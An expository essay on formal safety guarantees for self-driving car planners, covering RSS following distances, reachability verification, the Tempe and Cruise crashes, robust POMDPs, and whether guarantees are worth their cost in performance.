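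For comparison, *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (Keswani and Bhattacharyya, 2025) tested five methods that build safety into the learning as a limit on expected cost. It used recorded scenes from Waymo and nuPlan and assigned a cost of 2 to crashing or leaving the road. Adding a second network that predicted how soon the next violation would come lowered the average cost in seven of ten comparisons, but no method averaged less than 1.15 per scene on either dataset, with or without it. The reference expert driving averaged 0.16 on the Waymo scenes and 0.07 on nuPlan.

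### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A constraint that prevents crashes over the next second gives a lasting guarantee if it also ensures that the car will have a safe option afterwards. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which is designed to meet this condition.

RSS is meant to ensure that the car never causes an accident, as long as other road users stay within stated limits. It does not guarantee that the car will never be in a crash, since a car surrounded by others on a highway cannot stop them from driving into it.

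The simplest rule sets a minimum following distance:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car may accelerate at a rate of up to a, and afterwards it brakes at a rate of at least b. The front car brakes at a rate of at most B. The first three terms give the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last gives the distance the front car travels while braking. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

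Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave the values to regulators. For illustration, suppose both cars drive at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². Then

d = 6.9 + 0.25 + 27.7 − 12.1 = 22.8 metres

which is a gap of about 1.6 seconds. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| Values above | 22.8 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 25.3 m |
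| Front car may stop instantly | 34.9 m |
| Response time of 1 second | 34.4 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 13.6 m |

Allowing for more extreme behaviour strengthens the guarantee but reduces the number of cars a lane can carry. With cars 4.5 metres long, a lane at the 22.8-metre spacing carries about 1,830 cars an hour. If every driver had to allow for the car ahead stopping instantly, it would carry about 1,270.

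When the gap falls below d, the rear car must make the RSS "proper response". It may keep accelerating within the limit for the response time, and then must brake at a rate of at least b until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The formula ensures that no collision happens in the meantime. The car then starts again from a safe situation, so by induction it never hits the car in front. The planner does not have to look far ahead, and it needs only the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. Each of these vehicles limits the car's acceleration, and the strictest limit applies.

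*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a program for proving properties of systems that combine software and physical motion, to prove that no collisions occur along a lane. The proof also holds for Python code generated automatically from the model.

The original argument assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the front car. *Towards a Complete Safety Framework for Longitudinal Driving* points out that RSS doesn't cover the opposite case. Suppose the rear car is travelling at 20 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², while the front car is travelling at 15 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s². Ignoring response time, the rear car stops in 25 metres and the front car in 28, so the formula requires no gap. But the rear car is faster at first and closes the gap by 3.1 metres before their speeds match. If the gap were smaller than that, the rear car would hit the front car before either had stopped.

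RSS has similar rules for lane changes, junctions and pedestrians. A car with a green light must still brake for another car stuck in the junction if there is enough room to do so. If a pedestrian is waiting at a red light, the car may pass at normal speed. If the pedestrian then steps out too late for the car to stop, the car is not responsible under RSS. A reach-avoid rule would forbid that collision if it had any probability above zero in the model.

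### Keeping a stopping manoeuvre ready

*Online verification* checks each planned trajectory while the car is driving. A program computes every position that other road users could reach, and the trajectory passes only if it avoids them all. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) demonstrated the method in test drives with an automated vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University.

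As with RSS, the guarantee holds over time by induction, as Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer explain in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018). The car begins with a verified manoeuvre that brings it to a safe state, usually by stopping. At every step, the planner looks for a better trajectory that would still leave such a manoeuvre available at the next step. The car follows that trajectory if the planner finds one, and otherwise carries out the manoeuvre verified a step earlier.

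The prediction must cover the time until the car reaches its safe state. From 50 km/h, braking at 8 m/s² takes 1.7 seconds, during which another car at the same initial speed that doesn't brake travels 24 metres. Gentle braking at 2 m/s² takes 6.9 seconds, and the other car travels 96 metres. A gentle emergency stop therefore requires the car to keep clear of a much larger area, so the verification rejects more trajectories.

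*An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* (Pek, Koschi and Althoff) presents the check as an addition to existing planners, which can still use learned or sampled policies. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) defines the resulting guarantee as *legal safety*, meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as other road users follow the traffic rules. Althoff says in a press release from the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2020) that simulations showed no loss of driving performance.

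*SanDRA* (2025) applies the same idea to a car whose driving decisions come from a large language model. The system checks each decision against predicted traffic and computes fail-safe manoeuvres in parallel. On a highway, the car can reach a safe state without stopping, by switching to an adaptive cruise controller proven to keep a safe distance.

*Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving* (Kamran, Engelgeh and colleagues, 2021) tested a check of this kind at junctions with blocked views. The check assumes that a vehicle at top speed is just out of sight on every crossing lane, and that measurements of visible vehicles are wrong by up to three standard deviations. An action passes if, even then, the car could stop at least half a metre before the crossing point or clear it with half a second to spare. The car can creep forward for a better view, but only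 while it could still do one or the other.

The simulated drivers did not keep their distance from the car in the junction, so collisions were possible. No policy that used the check had a collision in training or in 30 test scenarios. The policies differed greatly in speed and comfort, as the results for exact sensors and mostly uncooperative drivers show. The last column measures how abruptly the safety layer intervened.

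| Policy | Average crossing time | Intervention score |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the fastest action that passes | 7.7 s | 84 |
| Learner with adjustable caution, fastest setting | 9.8 s | 25 |
| The same learner, most comfortable setting | 11.7 s | 10 |
| Standard learner | 20.0 s | 11 |

Both learners lost reward whenever the safety layer intervened. The standard learner became so cautious that it took 2.6 times as long as the simple rule, although the same safety layer protected the rule too. Most of the learner's delay therefore came from trying to avoid interventions. Kamran and colleagues did not test a policy without the safety layer, so their results do not show how much time the layer itself adds.

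## What the guarantee assumes about the road

No simulated car crashed under Kamran and colleagues' safety check, but the check assumed that hidden vehicles keep to a top speed and that measurement errors never exceed three standard deviations. Every other guarantee described so far is also conditional, because it covers all the runs in a model whose contents a designer chose. If something happens on the road that the model leaves out, the car can crash even if the planner calculated everything correctly.

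### A pedestrian who was not in the model

A support-based guarantee fails if the true state is missing from the belief support, because the planner guards only against states in that support.

A crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how this can happen. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's driving software, with a test operator at the wheel, hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives a timeline of how the software classified her.

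| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not on the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
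| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software's error would have invalidated a formal guarantee, although the software had none and was not a POMDP planner. It predicted paths partly from the goals it assigned to objects, and it did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road unless they were at a crosswalk. It could still have predicted the crossing from her movement if it had consistently recognised her as a pedestrian. It never did, which the NTSB attributes to a design that did not account for jaywalkers. Whenever the software reclassified her, it also discarded her earlier positions, which were evidence that she was walking steadily across the road.

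A POMDP planner that gave a person crossing there any initial probability above zero could have raised it with each new position.

The car had enough room to stop when the software first classified her as a bicycle. It was about 50 metres from the point of impact, and a stop from 44.6 mph takes about 42 metres within the software's limits on how hard and how abruptly it could brake.

The missing state was an ordinary one. Uber's test vehicles had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors.

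Uber later changed its software to include crossing mid-block as a possible goal and to keep an object's past positions when its label changed. In the company's own simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact and avoided the collision.

### Noise without a limit

A designer can also put too much into the belief support. Designers usually model sensor error with a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, which gives an error of any size a probability above zero. Suppose a sensor places a pedestrian 20 metres away, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. In the model, the pedestrian could be right in front of the bumper, 40 standard deviations from the reading. The probability is about 1 in 10³⁴⁹, but a support-based guarantee still has to cover this state. Any movement could then cause a crash, so the planner must keep the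 car still. If a pedestrian walking into a stationary car counts as a crash, the planner can't guarantee safety even by keeping the car still.

Noise in how the car moves causes a similar problem. According to *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization* (2025), a system with unbounded noise will eventually leave its safe set with probability one. Even if the risk of failure is one in a million per decision, a car that makes three decisions a second is more likely than not to fail within about 64 hours of driving.

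Designers who want certainty therefore use *bounded-error sets*, which list the errors that can occur and exclude all others. In an example from *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023), another car's position is known to within 0.1 metres and its speed is between 29.9 and 30.1 metres per second. A program computes everywhere the other car could go.

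The other driver's choices usually affect the predicted position much more than the sensor's errors do. Over three seconds, an error of 0.1 metres per second changes the predicted position by 0.3 metres, while braking at 8 m/s² changes it by 36 metres. The program removes movements that break traffic rules, such as overtaking past a no-passing sign, to keep the predicted area from filling the road.

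The resulting guarantee covers only lawful behaviour. *SanDRA*, the system that checks a language model's driving decisions, has the same limit. The woman in Tempe broke Arizona law by crossing where she did. A prediction restricted to lawful behaviour would have excluded her crossing, unless the software allowed for it again after detecting her in the road.

### What a cut-off leaves out

Suppose sensor errors follow a Gaussian distribution and the designer ignores any error beyond a chosen number of standard deviations. The table shows how often an error would exceed that limit if the sensor took ten independent readings a second.

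| Cut-off (standard deviations) | Readings outside the set | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6% | 2 seconds |
| 3 | 0.27% | 37 seconds |
| 4 | 0.0063% | 26 minutes |
| 5 | 0.000057% | 48 hours |

Most of these readings would do no harm, but the guarantee does not apply when they occur. A guarantee of certainty with a cut-off at three standard deviations is therefore probabilistic, and the designer has not stated the probability.

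Some cut-offs have a better justification. *Non-Gaussian Chance-Constrained Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Vehicles under Agent Uncertainty* (2020) points out that a Gaussian prediction gives some probability to places that road users cannot physically reach. Excluding those places does not make a plan less safe. But the paper's experiments cut predictions off at two standard deviations, which allowed less cautious plans. In two dimensions, a box of that size leaves out about 9% of the probability in a Gaussian prediction, and a road user may well be able to reach some of the excluded area.

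Another approach is to state the guarantee's probability explicitly. *Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) sets error bounds from past errors and enlarges obstacles to match. It then proves that the car avoids the real obstacles over a fixed period with probability at least 1 − α.

Such a bound is harder to keep on a long drive because the risks add up. For the method of Vahs and colleagues to guarantee a safe minute with 99% probability at ten measurements a second, the risk between one measurement and the next can be no more than about 1 in 60,000. The proof also assumes that a new measurement never turns a belief that counts as safe into one that doesn't. Vahs and colleagues did not see this happen in their tests, but they describe how it could.

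*Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving* (2020) combines both approaches. One planner allows for only part of the uncertainty so that the car can drive efficiently, while a backup planner prepares a manoeuvre that stays safe wherever another vehicle could go within the limits assumed for it.

### The freezing robot

Bounded sets can still be too large to leave the car any room. A pedestrian who can walk at 2 metres per second in any direction can, within three seconds, reach any point in a circle of radius 6 metres, which has an area of 113 square metres. If people are placed at random with one per 100 square metres, these circles cover about two-thirds of a plaza. With one per 10 square metres, they cover practically all of it.

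Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, calls the result the *freezing robot problem*, which he had earlier studied with Andreas Krause. The planner rates every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless evasive movements, although a usable path typically exists. Evasion can also be dangerous, as in one cafeteria run where the robot hit a wall while moving to make way for people.

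*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that large prediction errors can make a robot freeze, because overcautious predictions for each person can together block every route. But Trautman shows that the robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where each person will walk. When people approach shoulder to shoulder, their predicted paths leave no gap. They would probably move aside for the robot, but a planner that predicts each person separately cannot account for this.

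Trautman addresses this by modelling people and the robot as making room for each other. He tested the approach in 488 runs in a cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology. At densities near one person per square metre, the best version performed about as well as a human operating the robot remotely. A planner that didn't model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often.

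This remedy suits a planner that maximises expected payoff, because people usually step aside. A planner with a support-based guarantee can rely on it only if the model assigns zero probability to someone failing to move. The guarantee then fails if the robot meets someone who doesn't move, for example because they are looking at a phone.

### When no safe action is left

Roboticists call a state with no safe action an *inevitable collision state*. If the model is right, a planner that keeps its guarantee never reaches one, because every action it takes leaves another safe action available. A car in such a state has therefore encountered something outside the model, and the guarantee doesn't help it choose what to do next.

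If the model included every reckless thing another driver might do, the planner would never let the car set off, because an oncoming car on an ordinary two-way street could swerve across the centre line at any moment. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety avoids this problem by assuming limits on other drivers' behaviour.

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* that a shield with only a list of states to avoid may also end up blocking every action. Their reach-avoid shields keep the agent out of such dead ends, provided the model includes them.

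Suppose another driver pulls out of a side street and stops across the lane, 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. Even if the car brakes instantly at 8 m/s², it needs 12 metres to stop. It could also swerve, which avoids a crash with probability 0.8 but otherwise sends it into a tree at full speed. The last column gives the mean squared impact speed, counting no crash as zero, as a rough measure of severity.

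| Action | Probability of a crash | Speed at impact | Average severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 100% | 5.7 m/s | 33 |
| Swerve | 20% | 13.9 m/s | 39 |
| Keep driving | 100% | 13.9 m/s | 193 |

A planner that minimises the probability of a crash swerves. RAMCP's fallback, which picks the action with the lowest upper bound on risk, would also swerve if that bound were accurate. A planner that minimises either average or worst-case severity brakes instead. Swerving has the lower average severity only if the chance of hitting the tree is below about 17%.

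When a crash is unavoidable, a rule that considers only whether a crash happens does not favour braking over driving on. Uber's software in Tempe had a version of this flaw. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because of concerns about false alarms. After that second, the hardest braking the software allowed could no longer prevent the collision. The software was designed not to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

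The car hit the woman at 39 mph. Police estimated that the car could have braked at 0.92 g on that road. If full braking had begun 0.3 seconds after the software recognised the emergency, the car would have hit her at roughly 20 mph, with about a quarter of the energy. The NTSB concluded that the design had increased the risk of testing on public roads, and Uber changed it so that the car would brake hard even when it could not avoid a crash.

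Minimising severity is probably the better default for a car in this position. Swerving depends on a hurried estimate of what is beside the road, while braking usually reduces the harm whatever is there.

### When stopping does not end the danger

Many guarantees for driving depend on a final manoeuvre that brings the car to a safe state, usually a stop. Arizona's 2018 rules for driverless cars similarly describe a "minimal risk condition" as a reasonably safe state, such as a complete stop. But stopping may not end the danger if the car has just hit someone.

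On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her. Cruise describes the second impact as unavoidable. According to Fortune (2024), the robotaxi stopped after detecting her but wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. It then began to pull over while she was pinned between its wheels, dragging her 20 feet and causing severe injuries.

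Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its response and filed the firm's report with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). The firm's clients include both Cruise and General Motors, which had an ownership stake in Cruise (Smith, 2024). Cruise's claim that its robotaxi could not have avoided hitting the woman therefore deserves more caution than its admission that the robotaxi dragged her, which it had good reason to play down.

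Pulling over is sensible after a side impact, because a stationary car in a traffic lane can cause another crash, but it is the wrong response if someone is under the car. The safe action depended on a state that the software had estimated incorrectly, as in Tempe.

A planner that kept "a person is under the car" in its belief support could not have moved off under a guarantee. But if the support also included a vehicle that might hit the stopped car from behind, no action would have been safe, and the planner would again have needed a fallback. Rear impacts are a realistic concern. Of 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's test vehicles in autonomous mode before Tempe, 25 were rear-end crashes in which another vehicle hit the test vehicle. (The NTSB's count does not show how many of the test vehicles were stopping at the time.)

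### Wrong probabilities and missing transitions

A support-based guarantee can hold despite some errors in the transition model. Suppose GAP at the blocked junction succeeds with probability 0.3, not the 0.6 in the model. With a threshold of 5, the planner still tries GAP twice and then uses LOOK. Its expected payoff falls from 37 to about 23.3, which is less than the 25 it would get by looking immediately. The worst-case payoff is still 6.25 because the error doesn't change which runs are possible.

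Suppose instead that GAP causes a crash once in 100,000 attempts and the model omits that transition. The planner never checks for that crash, so the guarantee is false, even though the error in the probabilities is far smaller.

*Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) explains that the winning region depends only on the model's *graph*, which records which transitions are possible, and not on transition probabilities or rewards.

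In their 2022 paper, Carr and colleagues prove how much the graph may differ from reality. If the rule is only to avoid certain states, the graph must include every transition that can happen, but it may also include transitions that never do. These extra transitions make the shield stricter than necessary. (One sentence in the paper states this condition backwards, but the formal definition matches the version given here.)

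If a rule also requires reaching a goal, the graph has to be exactly right. If the model includes a chance that a broken-down truck ahead will move when it never will, the shield may let the car wait behind it forever.

Risk bounds have no such tolerance. The coin-toss policy at the junction has a 5% risk of a crash if the probability of a hidden car is 0.1. If the true probability is 0.2, the risk doubles to 10%.

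### Robust POMDPs

Designers often estimate transition probabilities from recorded traffic, so the estimates contain errors. A *robust POMDP* replaces each exact probability with a range. The designer specifies an *uncertainty set* 𝒫, which *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes as all the plausible transition probabilities, such as those consistent with a dataset. The planner then looks for the policy σ with the best expected payoff under the least favourable model in that set:

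max over σ of min over P in 𝒫 of E[payoff under σ and P]

The planner plays a game against an opponent, usually called nature, that chooses the probabilities. Suppose a crash at the junction has a payoff of 0 and the designer knows only that the probability of a hidden car is between 0.05 and 0.3. Nature picks 0.3, which makes GO worth 35, so the planner chooses to repeat GAP, which is worth 37.5. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (2024) gives an example in which a probability ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. If the probability of a hidden car had that range, GO would be worth only 5.

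With a range of 0.05 to 0.2, GO is worth at least 40, so the planner pulls out and may crash. This kind of robustness protects the average payoff from modelling errors but does not rule out the worst run.

In *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs*, Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues (2024) compute such policies by finding a small controller for one model in the uncertainty set, then finding the model in the set on which that controller performs worst. The next round trains on that model. The rounds are not proven to improve the controller each time, but the method can calculate exactly how badly a finished controller could perform within the set. It was competitive with an existing robust solver on four benchmarks.

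Their definition gives each transition either a probability of exactly zero or a range of probabilities above zero, so nature cannot add a transition that the designer omitted. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), a survey with the same main title as the 2026 introduction, notes that researchers often assume a fixed graph to keep the computation manageable. These methods therefore address errors in the probabilities, which a support-based guarantee already tolerates, but not missing transitions, which can invalidate the guarantee.

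More general uncertainty sets let nature choose whether a transition is possible, although the designer still has to anticipate that transition. Latha, Reji and colleagues (2026) prove two results for such sets in *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games*. Deciding whether some policy avoids all bad states on every run, whatever nature does, is EXPTIME-complete, as it is for ordinary POMDPs. Whether some policy can avoid them with at least a given probability is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every model.

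Latha, Žikelić and colleagues show in *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) that it is also undecidable whether a policy can guarantee an expected discounted payoff above a given threshold, although a program can approximate the best value as closely as required. Allowing for an uncertain model therefore makes it little harder in theory to avoid crashes with certainty, but exact questions about probabilities and averages have no general solution.

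### Which assumptions fail on real roads

In Tempe and San Francisco, the software misjudged what kind of situation the car was in. More accurate probabilities for the situations it did consider would not have helped. Two crashes are too few to establish a pattern, and these two became well known because their outcomes were serious. Still, they suggest that designers should check which states are missing before refining the probabilities of the others.

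In 2026, a Waymo car collided with a child in Santa Monica. If Waymo's account is right, the car's sensing and braking worked, but that doesn't settle whether the car was going slowly enough to have a safe action available when she appeared.

The car's reported speed was 17 mph before braking and under 6 mph at contact. Constant braking over a given distance reduces the square of the speed by the same amount whatever the starting speed. A fall from 17 to 6 mph reduces it by 17² − 6² = 253, so a car that started at just under 16 mph would have stopped before reaching the child. Even 16 mph may be too fast for passing a queue of stopped cars, because another child could step out closer to the car. A guarantee would have to cover the closest point at which one could appear.

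## Is a guarantee worth its cost in expected performance?

A car would have to drive very slowly to always be able to stop for a child stepping out from between parked vehicles. If a child could appear two metres ahead, and the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 8 m/s², it can go no faster than about 6.5 mph. At that speed, a kilometre of street lined with parked cars would take nearly six minutes, compared with a little over two at 17 mph.

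The case for accepting such costs has four premises, which Chatterjee and colleagues leave partly implicit:

1. A planner that maximises expected payoff lets a large enough gain offset a rare disaster.
2. Some outcomes are so bad that no such gain should offset them.
3. A planner can exclude those outcomes.
4. The loss in expected payoff is acceptable.

The break-even formula at the blocked junction establishes premise 1 for any finite crash penalty. Premise 3 holds if the model includes everything that can happen on the road. The loss in premise 4 varies a lot. On the RockSample benchmark, it ranged from almost nothing to 28%, depending on the threshold. Most of the disagreement is about premise 2.

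### What the two examples show

In the two examples given earlier, Chatterjee and colleagues prefer a certain payoff of 20 to an even chance of 100 or 0. They also prefer, in their 2018 paper, a 99% chance of 100 to a 1% chance of 10,000.

Many people would choose the same way, and so would a planner that maximises expected payoff if the designer entered different numbers. The certain 20 has the higher average if the bad outcome is worth less than −60 instead of 0. In the other pair, the planner switches to the safer gamble if winning nothing is worth −1.03.

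The most serious objection to premise 2 is that payoffs are supposed to measure how much each outcome matters. If an outcome with a payoff of 0 is unacceptable and one with a payoff of 20 is fine, the real difference between them is much larger than 20, and the designer should have set the payoffs further apart. With the right payoffs, the average already counts the disaster at its full weight, so a preference for the safe option shows only that the original payoffs were wrong.

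Neither example counters this objection, because both preferences are compatible with averaging. A counterexample would be someone who refuses the risky option no matter how small the chance of disaster or how large the gain.

### The continuity axiom

Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave the standard argument for averaging in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They proved that if a person's preferences among gambles satisfy certain axioms, there is a set of payoffs, called utilities, for which the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. In the usual modern version, there are four axioms:

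- *Completeness*: the person can compare any two gambles.
- *Transitivity*: if they prefer X to Y and Y to Z, they prefer X to Z.
- *Independence*: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, doesn't reverse the preference between them.
- *Continuity*: if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, there is some probability q, strictly between 0 and 1, at which the person is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble that gives C with probability q and A otherwise.

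Knox and colleagues rely on continuity when they calculate indifference points for driving rewards.

Suppose a car can either arrive a minute late for certain or take a gamble in which it arrives on time with probability q and otherwise crashes. Under a strict ban on crash risk, no value of q makes the two options equally good. If q is below 1, the ban rules out the gamble, so the car arrives late. If q is exactly 1, the car is certain to arrive on time, which is better than arriving late.

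No finite penalty can express such a ban. A ban has to hold at every crash probability above zero, and under the break-even formula the penalty needed to deter a gamble grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

An infinite penalty doesn't work either, because every action with any chance of a crash would have an expected payoff of minus infinity. If the car had no completely safe action, a 1% risk of a crash would score the same as a 99% risk.

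Preferences can be coherent without satisfying the continuity axiom. Hausner's *Multidimensional Utilities* (1954) shows that preferences satisfying the other axioms can be represented by a list of utilities in order of priority, where a lower one matters only if all the higher ones are tied. A designer could put the probability of a crash first and travel time second.

Guaranteed payoff optimisation (GPO), by contrast, only divides policies into permitted and forbidden ones. It doesn't rank the forbidden ones, and ranking them by expected payoff would break independence too. At the junction, repeating GAP is permitted and GO is forbidden. If there is also a 1% chance that a truck hits the car whatever it does, both policies can lead to a crash, so both are forbidden, and ranking them by expected payoff selects GO. Adding this risk reverses the choice, although it affects both policies equally.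 Ranking forbidden policies by crash probability avoids this.

### The price of each avoided crash

A ban is easier to judge by the payoff it gives up per crash avoided. The table compares GO with repeating GAP when a crash has a payoff of 0, assuming one unit of payoff is worth one cent. Choosing GAP on a clear road costs 12.5 cents on average, or about 22 seconds of a passenger's time at $20 an hour.

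| Chance of a hidden car | Payoff lost by never choosing GO | Payoff lost per crash avoided | In money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 7.5 | 75 | $0.75 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 12.45 | 12,450 | $124.50 |
| 1 in a million | 12.5 | 12.5 million | $125,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 12.5 | 12.5 billion | $125 million |

A guarantee forbids GO at all four junctions. If every crash is fatal, forbidding GO is good value at the first three, judged by the US Department of Transportation's 2020 figure of $11.6 million per life. At the fourth it is a poor use of money, because the $125 million it costs to prevent one death could save more than ten lives elsewhere.

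However, a planner with the right crash penalty would behave almost the same way as one with a guarantee. If every crash is fatal, the planner with the penalty waits whenever the chance of a hidden car is above about 1 in 93 million. If only one crash in a hundred is fatal and the others do no harm, that threshold rises to about 1 in 930,000. The two planners behave differently only below these thresholds, where estimates of the probability are least reliable.

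This near-agreement depends on caution causing little delay. If avoiding the risk meant an hour's delay, valued at $20, the planner with the right penalty would accept any risk of death below 1 in 580,000, while a guarantee would still require the delay.

### Risks that people already accept

Everyone who drives accepts some risk of killing someone. A person who believed that no convenience could justify any risk of a fatal crash would not drive to a restaurant. US roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so an average ten-mile drive has roughly a 1 in 8 million chance of involving a death. At $11.6 million per life, that risk costs about $1.40, and most trips are worth more than that to the person making them.

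Extra caution can also increase other risks. Other vehicles may hit an automated car from behind if it often brakes without an obvious reason. Passengers who find automated rides too slow may go back to driving. Suppose an automated car crashes a fifth as often as a human driver, and a guarantee halves its crash rate. If the slower rides lead more than 11% of passengers to drive themselves, the total number of crashes goes up. The planner's model normally leaves out former passengers' crashes, so a guarantee computed from it would not account for them.

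Eastwood, Alexander and Kelly (2016) warn in *Safe Multi-objective Planning with a Posteriori Preferences* that permitting only actions already known to be safe can be too conservative and greatly reduce performance. At the extreme, a car stops moving whenever it cannot rule out a collision.

### Why a rule may still be better than a price

The objection about payoffs assumes that designers can measure what matters, and Knox and colleagues give several reasons to doubt this. Breaking a traffic law can lead to a fine, lost time or prison, and there is no obvious way to put these on a single scale. They also found no research on how to measure whether a payoff function matches the interests of the people it affects.

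Even progress towards the destination is hard to score. If the reward is proportional to the distance covered, a car that always stops halfway has the same average reward as one that completes half its trips and never starts the others. Knox and colleagues say they would much rather use a taxi service that cancels half the time than one that always drops them off halfway.

Estimating the probability of a crash is at least as difficult as setting the penalty for one. A planner multiplies the two to decide whether a risky action is worthwhile, so an estimate ten times too low has the same effect as a penalty ten times too small. A support-based guarantee requires knowing only whether a crash is possible.

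This advantage is smaller than it looks, because designers still have to decide which events count as impossible, for example by choosing a cut-off for sensor errors. That decision still depends on a judgement about small probabilities, but it is made in a part of the model where reviewers may not look for it.

A rule can also be easier to audit than a crash penalty. An investigator can often check from recorded data whether a car kept the required following distance. To check whether a crash penalty was large enough, the investigator needs all the other rewards, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end a run. Only one of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied in detail described all of these thoroughly. But rules based on belief supports are harder to check than following distances, because an auditor has to review every transition the model leaves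 out.

A risk bound also implies a penalty for failure. With a 10% chance of a hidden car and a bound of 5%, the best policy at the junction is a random mixture of two policies, GO alone and three attempts at GAP followed by GO. Without the bound, these two would be equally good if about 80 were subtracted from the payoff of every failed run, so choosing the 5% bound in effect sets that penalty. The same bound would imply a different penalty at a different junction, so a fleet with one bound everywhere may give up a lot of expected payoff to avoid a crash in one place and very little in another.

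I am most persuaded by the reply that the people at risk are often not the people who gain. At the blocked junction, the passenger saves the 22 seconds, while the people in the other car share the danger. Adding everyone's payoffs together lets many small conveniences for passengers outweigh a stranger's life. Knox and colleagues list nearby pedestrians, cyclists and residents among those whose interests should count, along with passengers and manufacturers, but the designer sets the weights.

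Safety regulators already make a distinction of this kind. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the UK's Health and Safety Executive suggests that the highest tolerable risk of death is 1 in 1,000 per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 per year for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes a more general test in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), under which exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

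Ordinary traffic could pass this test, since most people at risk from cars also travel in them or depend on deliveries. A robotaxi that puts children outside a school at greater risk to save its passenger a few seconds is harder to justify. This argument supports giving more weight to harm to outsiders, or setting a tighter limit on the risk to them, but not banning all such risk, which would end driving.

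### Ranking objectives instead of adding them

Some researchers keep the priority of safety without requiring zero risk. Wray and Zilberstein (2015), in *Multi-Objective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, give a POMDP several reward functions in a fixed order. The planner first finds the best achievable value of the most important one, V₁*. It then keeps only policies whose value is close enough to that,

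V₁(policy) ≥ V₁* − δ₁

and optimises the next reward function among them. The number δ₁, called the *slack*, is the largest loss in the first objective that the designer will accept to improve the others.

Suppose the first objective at the junction is to minimise the probability of a crash and the second is to maximise expected payoff. With no slack, the car repeats GAP until it works. With a slack of 0.05, the best deterministic policy is to try GAP once and then choose GO, the same as under a 5% risk bound.

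Unlike a fixed threshold, this method always leaves the car with something to do. If every way of crossing carries some risk, a ranked planner looks for the lowest achievable risk and accepts anything within the slack. (If waiting forever is free of risk, the slack has to be large enough to permit a crossing.)

Wray and Zilberstein tested their planner on route choice for a semi-autonomous car, using road maps of ten cities. The planner had to keep travel time low and have the car drive itself for as much of the trip as possible. The test therefore shows that the method can handle ranked objectives on real road networks, but not how well it avoids crashes.

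Two actions almost never have exactly the same crash probability, so without slack a planner would accept an hour's delay to reduce the risk by one in a trillion. But with slack, adding an option can change the car's decision even if the car doesn't take that option. Suppose the slack is 1 in a million, and the car can take a fast route with a risk of 1.5 in a million or a slower one with a risk of 0.6 in a million. The risks differ by less than the slack, so the car takes the fast route. If a three-hour detour with no risk is also available, the fast route's risk exceeds the lowest by more than the slack, so the car takes the slower route.

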